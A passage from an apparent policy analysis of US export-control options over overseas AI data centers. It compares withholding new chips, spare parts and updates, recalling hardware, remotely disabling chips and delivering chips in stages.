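| Withhold spare parts, support and software updates | Yes, if suppliers comply | Slowly | The site can keep using the software it has |
| Suspend service at American-run sites | Yes | At once | Does not reach sites that local companies run |
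| Recall the hardware | Only if the host cooperates | Within weeks | Trained models remain |
| Disable chips remotely | No | At once | Needs new chips that buyers may refuse |

Withholding new chips is the most practical measure, and BIS already threatens to do it. Data centers that miss the February deadline for remote-access licenses but keep serving barred companies above the limit will "face future export restrictions". The pressure from a cutoff grows as chips improve. Nvidia's GB300, released in 2025, has almost four times the TPP of its H100 from 2022, so a country stuck with H100s would need almost four times as many chips to match neighbors using GB300s. But a cutoff would not reduce the computing power the country already had, which might be enough for the use that worried Washington.

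Withholding spare parts would add little at first. At the 0.45 percent replacement rate, a site without replacements would still have about 98 percent of its chips working after four years. Newer equipment may fail more often, and the site would also need parts for its cooling and networks. Without software updates, it would stop getting security fixes and might struggle to run newer models, but its existing models would still work.

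Disabling chips remotely would be the fastest way to stop them at sites that local companies run. In one proposed design, a chip whose license expired would run at 1 percent of its normal performance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the technology still needs research and that the main objection is political, since few governments would want a foreign government to be able to turn off their data centers. Researchers have suggested requiring several countries to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but have not worked out the details.

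Drafters can strengthen a cutoff without new technology by requiring chips to be delivered in stages. If a partner received its order in four equal yearly shipments, the United States could still withhold three-quarters of it after the first shipment. After the last, it could threaten only to withhold upgrades. Inspections would therefore be most effective before each delivery, when a failed audit could hold it up.
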